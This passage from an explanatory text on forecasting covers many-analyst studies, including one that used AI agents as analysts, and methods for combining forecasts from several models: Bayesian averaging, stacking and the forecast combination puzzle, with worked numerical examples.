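Auspurg and Brüderl made the same case against many-analyst studies. In an early one, 29 teams used the same data set to test whether soccer referees are biased against players with darker skin, and their estimates differed widely. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalyzed the data and argued that the teams had interpreted an unclear question differently. They found that with a precise question and explicit causal reasoning, the results varied only within a narrow range. In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2024) added that such studies should identify where the variation comes from, give analysts the incentives of normal research and combine the results properly. They judged some recent studies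 "overly pessimistic" because they had not done this.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas's 396 million regressions led to a similar exchange. They found that most predictors of welfare spending were significant in only 20% to 40% of the models, and that nearly all had many positive and many negative estimates. Changing the country sample, the period or the measure of the outcome affected the results much more than changing the control variables. Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the models were unjustified and caused most of the instability, and that a few carefully chosen models are a better test (LMU Munich, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025).

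In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered that researchers disagree about which models are justified. For example, scholars of democracy use several competing indices, and theorists do not agree on which countries a theory should cover. They noted that even within Auspurg's restricted set of models, more than 65% of the coefficients linking union membership to social spending were not significant.

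That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a high share of insignificant results may reflect parameter uncertainty alone. When the data are few, estimates can be insignificant even if every specification gives the same value. The spread of the estimates would be better evidence. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes a "robustness radius" that measures how far the quantities behind the robustness checks differ from the one behind the main specification, after allowing for sampling error and for the overlap between samples.

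When forecasters fix the outcome and the date, every specification forecasts the same quantity, and the actual result will eventually show which came closest. The objection that analysts are answering different questions applies only when the specifications change the outcome itself, for instance from total GDP to GDP per head. Forecasters can also remove some bad specifications by testing them on held-out data.

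The range of a multiverse also need not contain the future value. All eight specifications in the example assume that growth will continue at a past rate, so none forecasts a decline. If the outcome falls to 80, it will lie outside the range no matter how many more starting levels and estimation periods the forecaster tries.

### Using AI agents as analysts

Cost used to keep most researchers from running many specifications and reporting the spread. The largest many-analyst study in finance, with 164 teams, took roughly 27 person-years. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave a version of the same task to 150 AI agents for $1,558. Each agent worked alone and tested six hypotheses about how trading in a large American stock fund changed between 2015 and 2024.

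A few identifiable choices caused most of the disagreement among the agents. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. For the "realized spread", a measure of trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variance.

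Written reviews by other AI systems left the disagreement almost unchanged, but most of it disappeared when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. Forecasters who read one another's work may converge for the same reason, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of accuracy.

Gao and Xiao then designed a procedure that addresses the complaint about bad specifications. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, another rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten published studies, with 1,755 specifications in total, for tens of dollars per study.

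For the main claims, the share of valid specifications with the published sign ranged from 22% to 100%, and the share that were also statistically significant ranged from 0% to 78%. In three studies, the agents rated the authors' headline choice as invalid. Those authors might well disagree, so the screening does not settle which specifications are justified, but it records the reasons for each rejection before the results can influence them.

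The agents also considered fewer approaches than the human teams had, and different AI models consistently favored different approaches. A forecaster who relied on one AI model to list the options would therefore probably report too narrow a spread.

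## Combining forecasts from several models

After a forecaster discards specifications that are indefensible or fail on held-out data, several usually remain, but many users want a single forecast with one interval. *Model averaging* combines the remaining models' forecasts in a weighted average instead of picking one model. The weights can come from past errors or from probability theory, but equal weights have proved surprisingly hard to improve on.

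### The variance of a combined forecast

Suppose model i forecasts μᵢ with variance σᵢ², and the forecaster gives it a weight of wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

combined forecast: μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the weighted average of the models' own variances, which cover random noise and parameter uncertainty. The second is the variance between their forecasts, which measures model uncertainty.

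Fitted to the five observations from 100 to 146, the line forecasts 214 at time 10 and the exponential forecasts 259. If each forecast has equal weight and a standard deviation of 5, which is larger than the models' own formulas give, the combined forecast is 236.5, and each model's forecast differs from it by 22.5. The combined variance is 25 + 506 = 531, so the standard deviation is 23, more than four times that of either model. About 95% of the variance comes from the disagreement between the models. With 80% of the weight on the line, the combined forecast falls to 223, but its standard deviation is still about 19.

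The usual argument for combining forecasts is that their errors cancel. In 1906, for example, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. But Draper points out that a combined forecast has a smaller uncertainty than its inputs only if all the inputs are unbiased, and the line and the exponential cannot both be unbiased at time 10. Their average may still have a smaller error than a model picked at random, but its standard deviation is larger because it includes model uncertainty.

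### Weights from past errors

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), the economists Bates and Granger argued against choosing the better of two forecasts and discarding the other. The discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information, because it uses different variables or assumes a different form of relationship. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a smaller mean squared error than either set alone. They were more cautious about forecasts that differ only in functional form, since combining those does not necessarily improve on the better one.

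For two unbiased forecasts, the best weight is the δ from the encompassing test. With more forecasts, the formula needs a covariance for every pair, and 49 forecasts have 1,176 pairs. Bates and Granger also proposed a simpler version that ignores the covariances:

wᵢ = (1/MSEᵢ) / Σ(1/MSEⱼ)

Here MSEᵢ is the mean squared error of forecast i over some past period. MSEs of 4 and 5 give weights of 56% and 44%. Raising each 1/MSE to a power above 1 favours the more accurate forecast more strongly. The fifth power gives 75% and 25%, and a very high power gives nearly all the weight to the forecast with the lowest past MSE. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of this work, reports that weights ignoring the covariances between forecast errors did better in extensive tests than weights that included them, because forecasters can rarely estimate the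 covariances well.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging uses each model's probability of being the true one, given the data:

weight of model k = p(data | model k) × p(model k) / Σ p(data | model j) × p(model j)

The *prior* p(model k) is the probability the forecaster gives the model before seeing the data. The other term, the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the parameter values the forecaster thought possible beforehand.

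Bayesian model averaging makes the weights sensitive to assumptions that hardly affect the forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1. Normal priors with standard deviations of 10 and 100 are both almost flat over that range, so they give the same estimate. But the wider prior puts more of its probability on values inconsistent with the data, which lowers the model's marginal likelihood about tenfold. If two models each had a weight of 50%, widening the prior in one of them this way would cut its weight to about 9%.

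One model also tends to get nearly all the weight, because the odds between models multiply with each observation. If one model assigns each observation a probability 5% higher than its rival does, the odds in its favor are about 130 to 1 after 100 observations and 17,000 to 1 after 200. A forecaster would want this if the true model were on the list. But Yao and colleagues note that the weight still ends up on a single model when the true one is missing, namely the model closest to the truth by a standard measure of distance between distributions.

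Averaging can give one model nearly all the weight, as it does with the five observations. With equal priors and the approximation behind BIC, the odds between two models with the same number of parameters are the ratio of their sums of squared residuals raised to the power n/2. Those sums are 3.5 for the line and about 0.03 for the fitted exponential, so the odds are roughly 130,000 to 1 for the exponential. The combined forecast is then almost exactly the exponential's, and the variance between models nearly disappears. But if the forecaster knows that the measurement noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 2, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. In Draper's analysis of the Challenger data, three of the six models stayed nearly tied, so the average remained a mixture.

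Forecasters can also weight each model in proportion to e^(−AIC/2), which requires no priors on the parameters. Wang and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Stephan Kolassa in which combining exponential smoothing models with AIC or BIC weights gave more accurate forecasts than choosing one model by the same criteria.

### Stacking

Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, is a method for combining models with weights chosen to make the combined forecast accurate. The forecaster uses each model to forecast observations held out of its fitting, as in cross-validation, and then finds the weights that minimize the squared error of the combined forecast over those observations. Usually the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

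Suppose model A's held-out errors are −3, −1 and −2, and model B's are 2, 4 and 3. A is better, with squared errors totalling 14 against 29. But A always forecasts too high and B too low, so a mixture with 60% on A and 40% on B has errors of −1, 1 and 0, which total only 2 when squared. Bayesian averaging would score each model separately. If both models claimed a standard deviation of 1 for these forecasts, it would give A more than 99.9% of the weight and lose nearly all of the gain. (Three observations are far too few for estimating weights in practice.)

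Yao and colleagues extended stacking from point forecasts to whole probability distributions by choosing the weights that give held-out observations the highest average log probability. They recommended this over Bayesian model averaging when none of the models is true, which is the usual situation in forecasting.

Stacking also handles near-duplicate models better than equal weighting or Bayesian averaging with equal priors. If a forecaster adds an exact copy of one model to the list, those two methods shift the combined forecast towards that model, while stacking divides the same total weight between the copies. However, stacking weights models only by their performance on held-out data, which usually measures accuracy at short horizons.

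### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten econometric models under each of 12 scenarios, or sets of assumptions about factors such as supply, demand and growth. Their summary report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the ten models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion worldwide in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

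Draper recalculated the 1986 forecast from information available in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, and he weighted the ten models equally. The group had not estimated how far a model might miss even if its scenario came true, so he assumed errors with a standard deviation of 25% of each forecast. The combined forecast was $46 with a standard deviation of $30. Differences between scenarios contributed 354 of the total variance of 895, differences between models within a scenario contributed 363, and the assumed prediction error contributed 178. The published range had reflected only the differences between models for a single scenario.

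The new 90% range, $20 to $92, still missed the actual price of $13, which was just below the combined distribution's 1st percentile of $14. Draper argued that the wider distribution had at least made $13 conceivable, and that anyone using it would have hedged more. That is fair, but most of the widening was in the wrong direction, since the upper limit rose by $41 and the lower limit fell by $7. One scenario, with a probability of 4%, combined a sudden drop in production by the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries with buyers who responded little to price. Its average forecast was $121, and it alone accounts for about half of the total variance.

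### Simple averages in large comparisons

In *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models for Forecasting Macroeconomic Time Series*, Stock and Watson tested 49 methods on 215 monthly US series, such as industrial production, wages and interest rates, mostly from 1959 to 1996. Twenty-one methods were linear, mainly autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own recent values. Twenty-seven were nonlinear, either neural networks or models that shift gradually between two sets of coefficients, and one forecast no change. Each forecast used only data from before its date, but the data came from the versions available in 1997, which included later revisions.

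The table shows the mean squared forecast error relative to a standard autoregression on the last four months, averaged over the series. Figures below 1 mean a smaller error than the autoregression's.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all 49 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Weights proportional to 1/MSE | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Weights proportional to (1/MSE)⁵ | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
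| Median of all 49 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Whichever method had the smallest past error | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Autoregression with tests to choose its form | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No change | 1.76 | 2.14 | 1.83 |

At twelve months, combinations did worse the more weight they gave to the methods that had forecast best in the past, and using only the past best method was worse than ignoring past performance. Most of the nonlinear methods forecast worse than the linear ones, yet the average of their forecasts was slightly better than the average of the linear forecasts (0.88 against 0.90 at twelve months). Stock and Watson found the gains from combining surprising because every method used the same information, the series' own past. The gains therefore came from mixing functional forms and estimation methods, a case Bates and Granger had been less sure about.

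These results depend on a rule Stock and Watson used to replace extreme forecasts. If a method predicted a larger change than the series had ever shown, they substituted a forecast of no change, as a sensible person would. Without that rule, the simple average of all methods ranked almost last because of a few extreme nonlinear forecasts. The median, which is barely affected by a few extreme values, ranked first at six and twelve months.

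*Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) compares ways of combining forecasts of US output, inflation and interest rates, using the data forecasters had at each date from 1970 to 2005. The forecasts came from vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all of them. Each set of variables had 50 forecasts, which differed mostly in how they allowed for structural breaks. The simplest averages were consistently among the best methods, while combinations with weights estimated by regression were among the worst. Clark and McCracken prefer the explanation that nobody can tell in real time what kind of break has occurred, so it helps to average models that adapt at different speeds.

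The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 were combinations. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. A median of four simple models came sixth overall. But the second-placed entry used machine learning to set its weights, so equal weights can be beaten.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from research groups in April 2020, and more than 90 groups eventually contributed. Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the forecasts of deaths up to October 2021 and found that the combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any of the 27 individual models they compared it with. The individual models' performance varied greatly between places and periods, and only about two-thirds of them beat a naive baseline. The Hub first combined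 the forecasts by taking their mean, but switched to the median in July 2020 to limit the influence of outliers. Forecasts were still less accurate further ahead, with errors at 20 weeks three to five times as large as errors at one week.

Recent work still treats the simple average as the standard to beat. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) compares a more elaborate method with the simple average and with two versions of Bayesian averaging, one with weights from the full sample and one with weights from the latest 24 months. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes an earlier study that found "only a very modest case" for weights other than equal ones.

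### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights often produce more accurate combined forecasts than estimated weights do, which Stock and Watson named the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. In theory, estimating the best weights can only help, because equal weights are one of the possible choices. The usual explanation, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits to Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than better weights improve it.

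The earlier example of two forecasts with mean squared errors of 4 and 5 and an average product of errors of 1 shows the sizes involved. If the weight on the second forecast is w, the mixture's mean squared error is

2.71 + 7(w − 3/7)²

Equal weights give an expected error of 2.75, and using the best weight, 3/7, would reduce it by only about 1%. An estimate of that weight from n past forecasts has a standard error of roughly √(2.71/(7n)), which is 0.14 when n is 20. That raises the expected error to 2.85, above the 2.75 from equal weights. If conditions stay stable, the forecaster needs about 76 past forecasts before an estimated weight gives a lower expected error than equal weights.

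The problem grows with the number of models. At the start of their evaluation, Clark and McCracken had 17 past forecasts from which to estimate 50 weights. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (1986) found estimated weights so unstable that the combinations often did no better than a simple average, both in simulations and in forecasts of US national output by four well-known forecasters. In the M4 competition, by contrast, estimated weights did well, probably because a program could learn from thousands of series which methods suit which kind of data.

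According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights can also fail to beat equal ones because of structural breaks, or because the forecasts are so weak that the best weights are nearly equal. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy cannot distinguish combinations with estimated weights from those with equal weights. Some studies that found no advantage for estimated weights may therefore have missed a small one.

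Equal weights work only when the forecasts are about equally good. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls that a plausible default when a forecaster is unsure. If the second forecast in the example had a mean squared error of 16 instead of 5, equal weights would give 5.5, worse than the first forecast alone. The best weights would give 3.5, and a few past forecasts would be enough to estimate them roughly. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) found that two of five ways of estimating weights beat the simple average. A forecaster should therefore drop clearly bad models and give the rest equal weights.

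### When the average describes no possible future

A combined forecast draws only on the models the forecaster included. In Bayesian averaging, leaving a model out is equivalent to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise. Draper considered reserving some probability for "other" possibilities, but he saw no way to decide how much or where to put it. He asked, for example, how much probability a forecaster should have assigned to the 1973 oil embargo several years before it happened.

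Even when the right model is among those combined, the average forecast can be a very unlikely outcome. The example with forecasts of 214 and 259 assumes that either the line or the exponential is right. The chance that the outcome falls between 225 and 248, around the combined forecast of 236.5, is only 1.4%. A normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 23 would put it at 38%. In the example, 95% of the probability lies in two separate ranges, from 204 to 224 and from 249 to 269.

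Far enough ahead, the fastest-growing model dominates the average, even with a small weight. If the exponential gets 10% of the weight and the line 90%, the exponential still supplies about four-fifths of the combined forecast at time 60. Averaging the logarithms would reduce its influence, but the data cannot determine which average to use. When the forecast is a date, the average can be infinite, because this happens whenever a model that never reaches the target gets any weight. One of the four curves fitted to AI time horizons, for example, levelled off and almost never reached a one-month horizon.

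In such cases, separate scenarios are more useful than an average. Draper recommended that forecasters always show each model's forecast and weight beside the combined result, so that readers can judge whether combining them makes sense. Forecasters can also say when new data will distinguish between the scenarios. The line and the exponential are less than 5 units apart at time 5, but by time 7 they give 180 and 195, a gap of three standard deviations.
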